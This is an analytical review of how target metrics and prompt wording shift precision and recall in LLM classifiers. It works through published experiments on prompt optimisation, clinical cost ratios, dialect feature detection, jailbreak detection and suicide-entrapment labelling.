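An optimiser targeting macro precision would select Prompt E, even though that prompt gets ten more texts wrong. Recall and F1 would fall, as they did in the PromptFlow experiment. But here one added instruction was enough to raise precision by six points.

Even the formula for macro F1 can affect which prompt an optimiser selects. The table uses the mean of the three category F1 scores. The harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall is 80.0% for Prompt D and 81.2% for Prompt E, so an optimiser targeting that version of F1 would select Prompt E as well.

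In a task with one label per item, though, a recall target is an accuracy target, or a target for a version of accuracy that gives every category equal weight. Weighted recall always equals accuracy, because the weights cancel the denominators. Micro recall does too if unreadable replies count as misses. Macro recall equals accuracy when all categories have the same number of items, because every category's recall then has the same denominator. A prompt that gets more answers right will usually improve precision and F1 as well, which could explain why the recall target did so little damage in the PromptFlow experiment.

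Unreadable replies could have produced the same pattern. PromptFlow's prompts require the label in a fixed data format, which a model can get wrong. Suppose that out of 600 replies, 450 are correct, 90 are wrong and 60 are unreadable. Micro precision is 450/540, or 83.3%, and micro recall is 450/600, or 75.0%. A clearer format instruction then makes the 60 unreadable replies readable, and 45 of them are correct. Precision and recall are now both 82.5%. Recall has risen by 7.5 points and F1 has risen from 78.9% to 82.5%, but an optimiser targeting precision would have kept the old prompt because precision has fallen by just under one point.

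Either effect limits what the experiment can show about yes-or-no tasks, where labelling everything positive gives perfect recall. On the three-category task, labelling every text "sports" gives a macro recall of only 33%, so a recall target does not carry the same risk.

### Two targets for detecting faulty code

Lemos and colleagues asked the model whether code written for Pandas, a data-analysis library, was hallucinated. They used a public dataset of 647 questions with correct solutions, and had GPT-4o-mini generate four kinds of faulty code: code that had unreachable or redundant parts, had syntax errors, did not solve the problem, or failed on unusual inputs. Hallucinated code was the positive class.

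The starting prompt asked the model to reason step by step about three types of mistake. The optimiser kept this instruction and tried adding random sets of worked examples. Lemos and colleagues ran this search with recall as the target and again with exact match, which is the same as accuracy. They repeated each test three times.

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
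| GPT-4o-mini | Starting prompt | 64.0% | 58.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Recall target | 70.0% | 63.7% | 96.0% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy target | 82.0% | 75.5% | 94.6% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | Starting prompt | 77.3% | 81.5% | 70.6% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | Recall target | 81.0% | 79.0% | 85.6% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | Accuracy target | 80.0% | 82.6% | 76.0% | 79.1% |

The F1 of 83.3% for Llama with the recall target is probably a mistake. A precision of 79.0% and a recall of 85.6% give an F1 of 82.2%. Averaging over the three runs cannot explain the difference, because the mean of several F1 scores is never higher than the F1 calculated from the mean precision and mean recall.

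Lemos and colleagues do not give the size of the test set, but almost all of these percentages match, within rounding, what three runs on 50 pieces of code would produce if 25 of the 50 were hallucinated. That would mean 75 judgements of hallucinated code and 75 of correct code for each prompt. If this reconstruction is right, one piece of code changes recall by four points in a single run, and repeating the test on the same 50 pieces does little to reduce the uncertainty.

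### When the target has already reached its ceiling

With the starting prompt, GPT-4o-mini found every piece of hallucinated code, so its recall was already 100% and optimising for recall could not raise it. It also labelled about 72% of the correct code as hallucinated.

A search that targets only recall cannot choose usefully between prompts that all reach 100%. Suppose two sets of worked examples both keep recall at 100%, but one leaves the false-alarm rate at 72% while the other cuts it to 20%. Both score 100%, so the optimiser has to break the tie without considering false alarms. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) makes the general point that a DSPy optimiser finds the prompt that maximises the declared metric, which need not be a good prompt in any other respect.

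Small validation sets worsen this problem because prompts with imperfect recall can also score 100% and join the tie. A prompt that finds 96% of hallucinated pieces of code has a 36% chance of finding all of them in a sample of 25. An optimiser targeting recall can therefore return a prompt with lower recall than the one it started from. This may have happened with GPT-4o-mini, whose recall fell from 100% to 96.0%. On the reconstructed counts, however, that drop is only one missed piece of code per run, so it could also be due to chance in the test results.

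Precision rose from 58.4% to 63.7% under the recall target, although precision did not count towards that target. The most likely reason is that the added examples helped the model to recognise correct code. Other sets of examples might have raised precision as much or more, but the optimiser was not searching for them.

The starting prompt left plenty of room to improve accuracy. Its recall was perfect, so all of its errors were false alarms, and the only way to raise accuracy was to reduce them. The search cut the false-alarm rate to about 31% and raised precision by 17 points, so in this case the accuracy target acted as a precision target.

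The prompt from the accuracy search missed one more hallucination in 75 judgements than the prompt from the recall search, but raised 19 fewer false alarms. Its sensitivity, d′, was about 2.1, compared with 1.6, so it appears to distinguish hallucinations better, as well as striking a different balance between misses and false alarms. Even someone who cared mainly about recall could reasonably prefer the prompt from the accuracy search.

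The harm from a ceiling also depends on the optimiser. Lemos and colleagues rewrote instructions with MIPROv2, another DSPy optimiser, which returns a new instruction only if the target metric improves. If recall were already perfect on the validation data, optimising for recall with MIPROv2 would return the starting prompt unchanged. The search would be wasted, but recall would not fall.

### Starting with room to improve

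Llama 3.1-70B initially showed the opposite pattern, labelling only about 16% of the correct code as hallucinated but missing almost 30% of the hallucinated code. Optimising the prompt for recall raised recall by 15 points and lowered precision by 2.5 points. F1 and accuracy also rose.

This matches the predicted direction, but precision fell far less than it could have. Labelling everything as hallucinated would have given perfect recall and a precision of about 50%. The optimiser was unlikely to find a prompt that did this because it could change only the worked examples, and the instruction still asked the model to look for particular mistakes. An optimiser free to rewrite the instruction could have told the model to answer "yes" whenever it had any doubt.

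The signal detection formulas give a rough estimate of where the extra recall came from. The false-alarm rate rose from 16% to about 23%. If the model had moved along its original trade-off curve to that rate, its recall would have been about 79%, but it reached 85.6%. On this estimate, roughly half of the gain came from answering "yes" more readily and half from better discrimination. The estimate depends on only 50 pieces of code and on the formulas' assumptions.

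Optimising for accuracy left Llama's false-alarm rate unchanged and raised its recall to 76.0%. The prompt optimised for recall was slightly more accurate than the prompt optimised for accuracy (81.0% compared with 80.0%). The difference is one or two judgements in 150, so it is no evidence that optimising for recall is the better way to improve accuracy.

Lemos and colleagues also started from a much weaker prompt, which simply asked GPT-4o-mini whether the code was hallucinated. Its accuracy was 37.3%, worse than guessing. It labelled about 60% of correct code as hallucinated but only 35% of hallucinated code. MIPROv2 rewrote the instruction, and every metric roughly doubled:

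| Prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | 37.3% | 36.4% | 34.7% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten instruction | 74.0% | 76.3% | 69.4% | 72.6% |

The paper does not specify whether recall or exact match guided this search. The starting prompt was so poor that the choice may have mattered little, since a prompt that merely corrects the model's confusion about the task improves all the scores.

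### A recall target for detecting jailbreaks

The same study includes a search that targeted only recall, for a classifier that detects jailbreaks (requests written to get around a model's safety rules). Lemos and colleagues did not try a second target, so this experiment cannot isolate the effect of choosing recall, but it does show a recall search from a different starting point. They used 50 examples for training and 60 for development, balanced the two classes, and tested GPT-4o-mini on 50 requests. They ran the model through Microsoft's Azure service, whose content filter blocked many of the requests. This disrupted the optimisation so much that they searched only for worked examples and left the instruction unchanged.

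| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | Blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 77.7% | 82.35% | 80.2% | 8 |
| After the recall search | 86.36% | 100% | 92.68% | 6 |
| Majority vote, not optimised | 89.2% | 92.6% | 91.0% | 2 |

Both precision and recall rose, so the recall target again appears to have done no harm. However, Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the filter accounts for part of the high recall. The scores after the search match 19 jailbreaks found, none missed and three false alarms among the 44 requests that the filter let through. If the test set was balanced, with 25 jailbreaks, all six blocked requests were jailbreaks, and counting them as misses would reduce recall from 100% to 76%.

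The filter also blocked a different number of requests for each version, so each was scored on a different set. The version in the last row used the most common of several answers from the model. It came within two points of the optimised version's F1 without any search, and a difference that small on fewer than 50 requests could easily be chance.

Lemos and colleagues also compared these versions with a prompt they wrote by hand, but the recall (100%), precision (72.4%) and accuracy (59%) published for that prompt cannot all be right. With perfect recall, every error is a false positive, so an accuracy of 59% would mean that false positives make up 41% of the answers. A precision of 72.4% requires about 2.6 true positives for each false positive, so true positives would make up 108% of the answers. The claim that the optimised version kept the hand-written prompt's perfect recall while improving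 its precision therefore relies partly on inconsistent figures.

### How the starting point determines the direction

Whether optimising for F1 raises or lowers precision depends on the starting prompt, and the F1 formula shows which way a given prompt is likely to move. If P is precision and R is recall, a small increase in recall raises F1 at a rate of 2P²/(P + R)², while a small increase in precision raises it at a rate of 2R²/(P + R)². A small increase in recall therefore raises F1 by (P/R)² times as much as an equal increase in precision.

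On the Pandas task, GPT-4o-mini started with a precision of 58.4% and a recall of 100%, so a one-point change in precision would affect F1 about 2.9 times as much as a one-point change in recall. Llama started with a precision of 81.5% and a recall of 70.6%, so a one-point change in recall would affect F1 about 1.3 times as much as the same change in precision. If precision and recall were equally easy to improve, optimising for F1 would favour precision for GPT-4o-mini and recall for Llama.

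Lemos and colleagues optimised for accuracy instead of F1, with much the same effect. On a balanced test set, accuracy gives equal weight to the share of positives the model misses and the share of negatives it mislabels. GPT-4o-mini initially missed no positives but mislabelled 72% of negatives, so it could improve only by answering "yes" less often. Its precision rose by 17 points and its recall fell by five. Llama initially missed 29% of positives and mislabelled 16% of negatives, so it had more to gain from finding extra positives. Its recall rose by five points and its precision by only one.

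The F1 result in the PromptFlow experiment fits the same rule if the starting prompt had higher precision than recall, as it would if the model left some texts without a readable label. A gain in recall would then raise F1 more than an equal gain in precision, so optimising for F1 would favour prompts with higher recall, even at some loss of precision. The finding that an F1 target raises recall at the expense of precision therefore does not hold in general.

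The starting prompts also help to explain why none of the recall searches badly damaged precision, although the threshold calculations allow it. Those calculations hold the ranking of the items fixed, but the starting prompts left room to separate positives from negatives better, which can raise recall without adding false alarms. Once an optimiser has found most of those improvements, any further gain in recall has to come from making the model answer "yes" more often, which is more likely to lower precision.

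GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-70B are old models by late-2026 standards. A newer model may start with a different balance of misses and false alarms on the same task, so the direction of these changes may not carry over. The starting prompt's precision and recall on labelled examples are a better guide to the effect of optimising for a given metric.

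## Experiments that ask for precision or recall, and why precision can be harder to raise

In the PromptFlow and DSPy experiments, the optimiser used the target metric, but the prompts did not mention it to the classifying model. A user can also put the target in the prompt by telling the model which kind of error to avoid. These experiments need no search, and they help test the PromptFlow paper's claim that precision is harder to improve than recall.

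### One sentence about the worse error

Yoon and colleagues added one sentence to a plain prompt. To ask for precision, they told the model that wrongly choosing the positive class has worse consequences than wrongly choosing the negative class. To ask for recall, they told it the reverse. They tested GPT-4o-mini and a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on two tasks. In CoLA, a collection of sentences from linguistics publications, the positive class is "grammatically acceptable". In CliniFact, it is "the abstract supports this claim from a clinical trial".

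| Model and task | Wording | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CoLA | Plain | 86.8% | 54.7% | 67.1% | 63.4% |
| | Precision | 75.9% | 45.8% | 57.1% | 53.3% |
| | Recall | 75.4% | 66.0% | 70.4% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, CoLA | Plain | 91.4% | 87.7% | 89.5% | 85.8% |
| | Precision | 91.0% | 89.0% | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| | Recall | 86.9% | 92.9% | 89.8% | 85.4% |
| Llama, CliniFact | Plain | 33.8% | 97.6% | 50.2% | 49.1% |
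| | Precision | 31.2% | 92.8% | 46.7% | 44.3% |
| | Recall | 32.4% | 97.6% | 48.7% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, CliniFact | Plain | 66.0% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 83.2% |
| | Precision | 67.0% | 73.5% | 70.1% | 83.5% |
| | Recall | 66.0% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 83.2% |

The precision wording lowered precision in three of the four cases. In the fourth, GPT-4o-mini on CliniFact, precision rose by one point. If the test set had 83 supported claims among 316, which fits those figures, the added sentence removed two false positives and one true positive. The recall wording raised recall for both models on CoLA but did not change it on CliniFact.

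The accuracy column makes it possible to work out the prevalence, which the paper does not state. If b is the prevalence, P the precision and R the recall, misses make up b(1 − R) of all items and false positives make up bR(1 − P)/P. Together they equal 1 − accuracy, so

b = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P].

This gives about 69% for CoLA and 26% for CliniFact, which are also the precisions a model would have if it always answered "yes". On CoLA, that model would have an F1 of 82%, which is better than Llama's F1 with any of the three wordings. On CliniFact, Llama's precision of 33.8% is not far above 26%, because it labelled about three quarters of the claims as supported.

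Prevalence also lets us calculate the false-alarm rates, which show what went wrong with Llama on CoLA. With the precision wording, the model labelled about as many sentences acceptable as before, but its false-alarm rate rose from roughly 18% to 32% while its recall fell. Its sensitivity, d′, dropped from about 1.0 to 0.4 with the precision wording and to about 0.5 with the recall wording. Adding a sentence about either error seems to have made the model worse at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. The recall wording worked more as intended on GPT-4o-mini. Recall rose by five points and the false-alarm rate rose from about 18% to 31%, with d′ nearly unchanged, so the model moved along its trade-off curve.

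Neither added sentence specifies how much worse one type of error is than the other, or which borderline cases the model should reject. This wording's failure on two models from 2024 is weak evidence about precision in general.

### Stating the cost of each error

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave models more exact instructions. Four models read descriptions of 768 patients and judged whether each had a high or low risk of diabetes. The prompt stated how many times as costly a missed case was as a false alarm, using 11 ratios and three phrasings.

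A model that used this information correctly would answer "high" more readily as the stated cost of a miss rose, and less readily as the stated cost of a false alarm rose. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing passed this test when the stated cost rose from 2 times to 20 times. The two larger models, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, each passed with one phrasing and failed with the other two. In eight combinations, the larger number shifted the answers in much the same direction whichever error it described. Simple statistical probes of the models' internal activations could recover both the patient's risk and which error had the higher stated cost, so the models had encoded the information but did not reliably combine it into a decision.

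Newer models do better. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models whether patients in written case descriptions needed emergency care. The prompts gave seven ratios for how serious a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral, ranging from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5.4 followed the ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to them when reasoning was at its lowest setting. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction, but by less than the ratios called for.

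The capable models made fewer referrals when the prompt heavily penalised unnecessary ones, and more when it heavily penalised missed emergencies. Yamin and colleagues do not report precision, but the models ranked the cases well, so referring only the likelier emergencies should normally raise it. The CoLA and CliniFact experiment may therefore have failed partly because its models had limited ability to follow such an instruction.

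### A prompt written to reduce false positives

A more detailed request for precision did work in a study of African American English. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, asked models whether any of five grammatical features of this variety occurred in 100 interview excerpts. One feature is copula deletion, the omission of a form of "to be", as in "she fun".

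The baseline prompts, which contained a definition, an example and annotation guidelines, produced many false positives, so the researchers had each model write a new prompt for each feature. The researchers told each model that the current judgements included too many false positives, that precision was the priority, and that the new prompt should help exclude cases that only resemble the feature. The scores below are macro averages over the five features.

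| Model | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Baseline | 74% | 99% | 84% |
| | Precision-first | 85% | 98% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | Baseline | 49% | 95% | 62% |
| | Precision-first | 57% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Baseline | 51% | 92% | 62% |
| | Precision-first | 61% | 75% | 65% |

Precision rose by 8 to 11 points in every case, but recall fell by anywhere from 1 to 17 points. The F1 gains were statistically significant for both versions of Gemini but not for GPT-4.1 mini.

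The comparison changes two things at once, since the models wrote the new prompts and people finalised the old ones. The instruction to reduce false positives was also based on results from the same 100 excerpts, so the gains may be slightly smaller on new data.

The results for single features explain why GPT-4.1 mini paid so much more. Its published precision and recall imply these counts, with the number of correct positive labels first and the total number of positive labels second:

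| Feature | Excerpts with the feature | Baseline | Precision-first | Change in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" ("he be walking to school") | 12 | 12 of 24 | 12 of 17 | 50% to 71% |
| Missing "-s" ("when he come down here") | 14 | 14 of 61 | 12 of 29 | 23% to 41% |
| Multiple negation | 11 | 11 of 21 | 10 of 16 | 52% to 63% |
| Copula deletion | 30 | 23 of 52 | 12 of 26 | 44% to 46% |
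| "Is" or "was" with a plural subject | 28 | 23 of 27 | 16 of 19 | 85% to 84% |

For the missing "-s", the new prompt removed 32 positive labels, and 30 of them were wrong. For copula deletion it removed 26, of which 11 were correct. That is almost the proportion that random removal would have produced, so recall fell from 77% to 40% and precision hardly moved. For "is" and "was", where precision was already high, seven of the eight labels removed were correct. The counts are small, but they suggest that for copula deletion and for "is" and "was", the model became less likely to answer "yes" but no better at telling correct labels from wrong ones.

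Reasoning helped much more than the precision-first prompt. With the baseline prompt, turning reasoning on raised Gemini's precision from 49% to 74% and its recall from 95% to 99%.

### A decoding setting that changes the balance

Precision can also change without a change to the prompt's wording. In *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction*, Staruch and Graliński (2026) varied the repetition penalty, a setting that changes the model's scores for words already in the prompt or the output. Values below 1 make the model more likely to copy the original text, so it makes fewer corrections, and values above 1 have the opposite effect. In this task, precision is the share of the model's corrections that are right, and recall is the share of the necessary corrections that it makes.

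These results are for two models on an English test set. The researchers gave Gemma2-9B a prompt but no extra training, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B for the task.

| Model | Penalty | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, prompt only | 0.90 | 48.4% | 68.4% | 51.4% |
| | 1.00 (no penalty) | 45.4% | 69.4% | 48.8% |
| | 1.10 | 40.4% | 68.3% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 71.1% | 51.4% | 66.1% |
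| | 0.95 | 72.5% | 59.6% | 69.5% |
| | 1.00 (no penalty) | 69.6% | 65.0% | 68.6% |
| | 1.05 | 62.2% | 68.1% | 63.3% |

For the fine-tuned model, lowering the penalty to 0.95 raised precision by 2.9 points and cut recall by 5.4, but F0.5 rose by only 0.9. On a Ukrainian test set, the same change raised precision by 5.7 points and F0.5 by 0.7. As in the 1,000-item example, much of the change in precision and recall doesn't show in F0.5, the main score for these benchmarks. F0.5 changed more for models without fine-tuning, rising by up to 7.2 points.

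Precision was clearly the easier score to raise with Gemma. The model made too many corrections by default, so a lower penalty raised precision by three points and lowered recall by only one. A higher penalty lowered both. With the fine-tuned Qwen model, making fewer corrections helped precision only up to a point. Going from 0.95 to 0.90 reduced the number of corrections, but both precision and recall fell.

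### What it takes to raise precision

The simplest argument that precision can be harder to raise than recall is that labelling everything positive guarantees 100% recall, and no such strategy exists for precision. Smaller random changes can also raise recall but not precision. If a model withdraws half of its positive labels at random, recall falls by half and expected precision stays the same. If it gives a positive label to a random half of the remaining items, it finds about half of the positives it had missed. GPT-4.1 mini came close to random withdrawal on copula deletion.

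The formula for precision shows what has to improve. With H for recall and FA for the false-alarm rate,

P / (1 − P) = [b / (1 − b)] × [H / FA].

A new prompt cannot change the prevalence, b, so it can raise precision only by raising H/FA, which means removing a larger share of the false positives than of the true positives. With recall unchanged, raising precision from 50% to 75% requires removing two thirds of the false positives, and raising it from 50% to 90% requires removing eight ninths.

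Asking an LLM to label only the items it is surest about may not raise precision, because its stated confidence may not separate right answers from wrong ones. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 open-weight models whether one variable directly causes another, and compared the answers with published causal graphs. The models gave a confidence of at least 80% in 80.8% of the cases where they mistook an indirect cause for a direct one, and in 84.6% of the cases where they got the direction of causation wrong. Telling these models to answer "yes" only when they were at least 80% sure would have removed few of these errors.

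Precision is even harder to raise when positives are rare. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini had a recall of 87.7% and a false-alarm rate of about 18.4% on CoLA. The next table applies these rates to data with fewer positives and gives the false-alarm rate the model would need to reach 90% precision at the same recall.

| Prevalence | Precision | False-alarm rate needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
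| 69% | 91% | 21.7% |
| 26% | 63% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 35% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.1% |

Recall is 87.7% in every row. Precision fell similarly in practice on the causal graphs. For the larger models, it averaged 61% on the smallest graph, where 8 of 42 possible links were real. It averaged 2% on the largest, which had 186 variables and a much smaller share of real links. Recall also fell, from 83% to 48%, so the largest graph was harder in other ways too. The smallest graph may also have been in some models' training data.

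The remaining false positives are often near-misses. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the models wrongly accepted 40.0% of indirect links and 36.0% of reversed ones, compared with 28.2% of other pairs with no direct link. Giving the models worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning often raised recall without a comparable gain in precision. De Timmerman and colleagues found that about 96% of the passages their models quoted in support of false positives were really in the transcript. The models had misclassified them, for example by labelling "we was" as copula deletion even though the verb is present. A general warning about false positives does not specify what separates such cases from true positives, and a model needs that information to reject them.

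A clearer definition can raise precision. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, a 2026 comparison of LLMs with the specialised classifiers in published papers, lists unstated annotation conventions as one cause of poor results from LLMs without task-specific training. One sign of this cause is that accuracy recovers when the prompt states the convention. Examples alone may help less. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports that adding ten examples only modestly lowered GPT-4.1's false-positive rate on medical error detection.

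Some apparent false positives are mistakes in the reference labels. If annotators overlook 10 of 100 real positives, a classifier that finds exactly the 100 real positives will have a measured precision of 90% and a recall of 100%. Label mistakes can also lower measured recall. If the annotators instead label all 100 correctly but also mark ten negatives as positive, the same classifier will have a measured precision of 100% and a recall of 91%. In the African American English study, a single linguist labelled the excerpts and no speaker of the variety checked the labels, so either kind of mistake is possible.

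Vague definitions create a related problem because they leave the right label unclear. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated annotation tasks from 14 political science papers with 13 LLMs and three human coders. Disagreement between LLMs and people was concentrated in the texts that also divided the human coders, and clarifying a vague codebook reduced the disagreement. A prompt search to remove "false positives" in such texts may only fit the prompt to one annotator's habits.

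### Whether LLM classifiers over-label by default

If most of a model's errors are false positives, high recall will look easy to achieve and high precision hard. A classifier's recall is higher than its precision exactly when it produces more false positives than misses, which means it labels more items positive than are actually positive. This was true of 68 of the 72 combinations of model and dataset in Kumar and colleagues' study. When no costs were stated, the four models that Liu and colleagues tested on diabetes risk identified 88% to 98% of the patients who had the condition but also flagged 51% to 72% of those who did not.

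LLMs that judge other models' work can have the same bias. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 LLMs decide whether feedback on students' code was valid. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

Studies of literature screening often report a similar pattern, but it may be deliberate. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a screening tool whose prompt tells the model to include a paper when in doubt. A high false-alarm rate under that instruction is weak evidence of how the model would screen without it.

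There is also good evidence of the opposite tendency, towards answering "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, compared a neutral choice, such as "valid" or "void", with a yes-or-no version of the same question about legal texts. In English, the five models chose the second option 31% to 203% more often when it was worded as "no". Most of them also said "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, so the bias was towards the word itself. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

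*MultiSoc-4D* (2026) tested LLMs on Bengali social media posts. The models missed about 80% of the 46 hateful posts and 75% of the 35 sarcastic ones. In *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B did well on the negatives but found none of the 49 Turkish light-verb expressions, in which a verb with little meaning of its own combines with another word.

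Even on the same task, models can differ in how much they over-label. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 found 90.0% of the relevant papers and correctly rejected 70.9% of the others, while GPT-4 found 80.6% and correctly rejected 99.6%. Over-labelling is common but not consistent, and it seems to depend on the model, the language and the form of the question.

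### When recall is harder to raise

Labelling everything positive is an easy way to raise recall, but only if precision is allowed to fall. If precision has to stay the same, raising recall also takes discrimination, because the model has to tell the positives it missed from the true negatives. Which score is harder to raise then depends on where the remaining errors are.

When a cautious starting prompt produces few positive labels, most of the errors are misses. If 5% of the papers in the screening comparison were relevant, GPT-3.5's precision would be about 14% and GPT-4's about 91%. GPT-4's precision could rise only a little, but it would still miss almost a fifth of the relevant papers. The Turkish example is more extreme. Telling Llama to answer "yes" more often would raise its recall, but if it could not recognise the expressions, most of the new positive labels could be wrong.

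A common positive class has a similar effect because precision starts high. About 92.5% of the feedback that Jain and colleagues used was valid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback therefore has a precision of 94%, even though it accepts three quarters of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the most of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its precision would be about 96%, less than two points higher than the first judge's, and its recall would be 12 points lower. If "invalid" were the positive class, the first judge's recall would be only 25%.

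Precision is easier to raise when recall is already near its maximum, as it was for GPT-4o-mini on the Pandas task. The baseline prompts for African American English also had near-maximum recall, and precision then rose with little loss of recall, except with GPT-4.1 mini.

A cautious model can still have low precision. ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, identified only 48% of the emergencies in the case descriptions that Yamin and colleagues reanalysed, and wrongly referred about 10% of the other patients. Because only 64 of the 576 cases were emergencies, its precision was about 38%. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it identified rose by roughly half with no increase in unnecessary referrals, so a prompt that asked for higher recall also raised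 precision.

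## Case reports of prompts tuned on a single score

People who tune a prompt for practical work rarely repeat the search with a second target metric, so their reports cannot isolate the effect of the metric they chose. The reports can show which errors a team accepted and who had to deal with them. In one unusually detailed log from 2024, an expert spent about 20 hours tuning a GPT-4 prompt by hand, over 47 recorded steps.

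### Detecting entrapment in posts about suicide

The task was to find signs of entrapment in posts from an online forum that supports people with suicidal thoughts. Entrapment is the wish to escape an unbearable situation combined with the belief that there is no way out, and it helps predict a suicidal crisis. Two trained coders labelled 221 posts. The engineer used 121 of them for development and the other 100 as a test set, and ranked prompts by their F1 during development.

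| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of entrapment only | 25% | 100% | 40% |
| Ten labelled examples added | 30% | 91% | 45% |
| Project email, "explicit only" rule, one example of faulty reasoning | 39% | 33% | 36% |
| The same, plus ten labelled examples | 33% | 10% | 15% |
| Email pasted twice and the rule, no examples | 29% | 92% | 44% |
| The same, plus ten examples with reasoning | 38% | 86% | 53% |
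| The same, with twenty examples | 33% | 94% | 49% |

The first prompt labelled four posts positive for every real case. The share of all posts it labelled positive depends on the prevalence, which can be estimated from a later log entry. That entry lists four unnamed figures that are consistent with F1 (42.9%), accuracy (50.5%), recall (85.7%) and precision (28.6%), and the formula applied earlier to CoLA then gives a prevalence of about 22%. If all the development posts had that prevalence, the first prompt labelled about 87% of them positive. Always answering "yes" would have given an F1 of 36%, only four points below the first prompt's, and F1 could change by that much when the engineer reran a prompt.

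The engineer noticed the false alarms and told the model to count only posts whose writers explicitly said that they felt trapped. The researchers later judged this rule a mistake, because clinical experts found that people can express entrapment implicitly. F1 fell from 45% to 36% when the engineer added the rule, but the engineer kept it, and the best hand-written prompt still contained it. That prompt still had a recall of 86%, so no one could tell from its F1 of 53% that one of its instructions contradicted the concept of entrapment.

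The researchers' overview of the exercise swaps the winning prompt's precision and recall, giving them as 86% and 38% instead of 38% and 86%. F1 is 53% either way, so checking it would not have revealed the error.

Some of the gain came from the engineer accidentally pasting an email about the project's aims into the prompt twice. Deleting the duplicate lowered F1 from 53% to 45% and recall from 86% to 74%. Replacing the names in the email with other names had almost the same effect, and adding a third copy did not help. The scored posts included roughly 20 real cases, so a 12-point fall in recall is two or three posts, and chance could explain much of the difference.

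### What other targets would have selected

The researchers concede that weighting precision and recall equally was probably wrong for this problem, because missing someone at risk may do far more harm than a false alarm. Which prompt in the same log scores best depends on the target metric. The accuracy result uses the estimated prevalence of 22%.

| Target | Winning prompt | Precision | Recall |
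|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Description only | 25% | 100% |
| Precision | Rule and one example of faulty reasoning | 39% | 33% |
| Accuracy | The same, plus ten labelled examples | 33% | 10% |
| F1 | Ten examples with reasoning | 38% | 86% |
| F3 | Twenty examples with reasoning | 33% | 94% |

If the engineer had tuned for recall, the search would have ended at the first prompt. Tuning for precision would have gained one point of precision over the prompt with the best F1, but lost 53 points of recall. Tuning for accuracy would have led to a prompt that missed nine out of ten real cases. The prompts with ten and twenty examples have nearly equal F2 scores, so a moderate preference for recall would not clearly have changed the engineer's choice. These comparisons are approximate, because the engineer left out posts that served as examples and so scored the prompts on slightly different sets.

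The researchers also ran a DSPy optimiser for 16 iterations to maximise F1. On the test posts, the resulting prompt reached a precision of 38.5%, a recall of 95.2% and an F1 of 54.8%. Those figures fit 20 of 21 real cases found, with 32 false alarms among the other 79 posts. The threshold theorem predicts high recall when F1 is the target on a hard task. If 55% were the best achievable F1, a calibrated classifier would maximise F1 by labelling a post positive whenever its probability exceeded about 27%.

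The automated prompt, which included neither the email nor the mistaken rule, did much better on the test posts than the hand-written ones. But it ran on a different version of GPT-4, so the automated search may not account for all of the difference.

### Rare labels in a travel catalogue

In *Prompt Smart, Pay Less* (2025), Choudhari, McIlwraith and colleagues optimised prompts for Viator, which sells tours and activities. The model had to give one label to each of 2,500 products in ten destinations, choosing from 12 to 23 labels depending on the destination. They selected prompts by macro F1 but reported weighted F1 on the test products.

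The choice between macro and weighted F1 probably made little difference to the search, because the training samples contained at most four products per label and the two averages are equal when every label has the same number of items. They can differ widely on the test products, which kept their natural imbalance.

In Lisbon, the labels "Bar Hopping", "Iconic Sites Tour" and "Lisbon Hills" each had an F1 of zero. The unweighted mean of the 16 label scores the team lists is about 69%, but it would be 85% without those three. Each zero came from a single error, so each label had at most one product among the 213 in the test set. Together, the three zeros can therefore directly lower weighted F1 by no more than 1.4 points.

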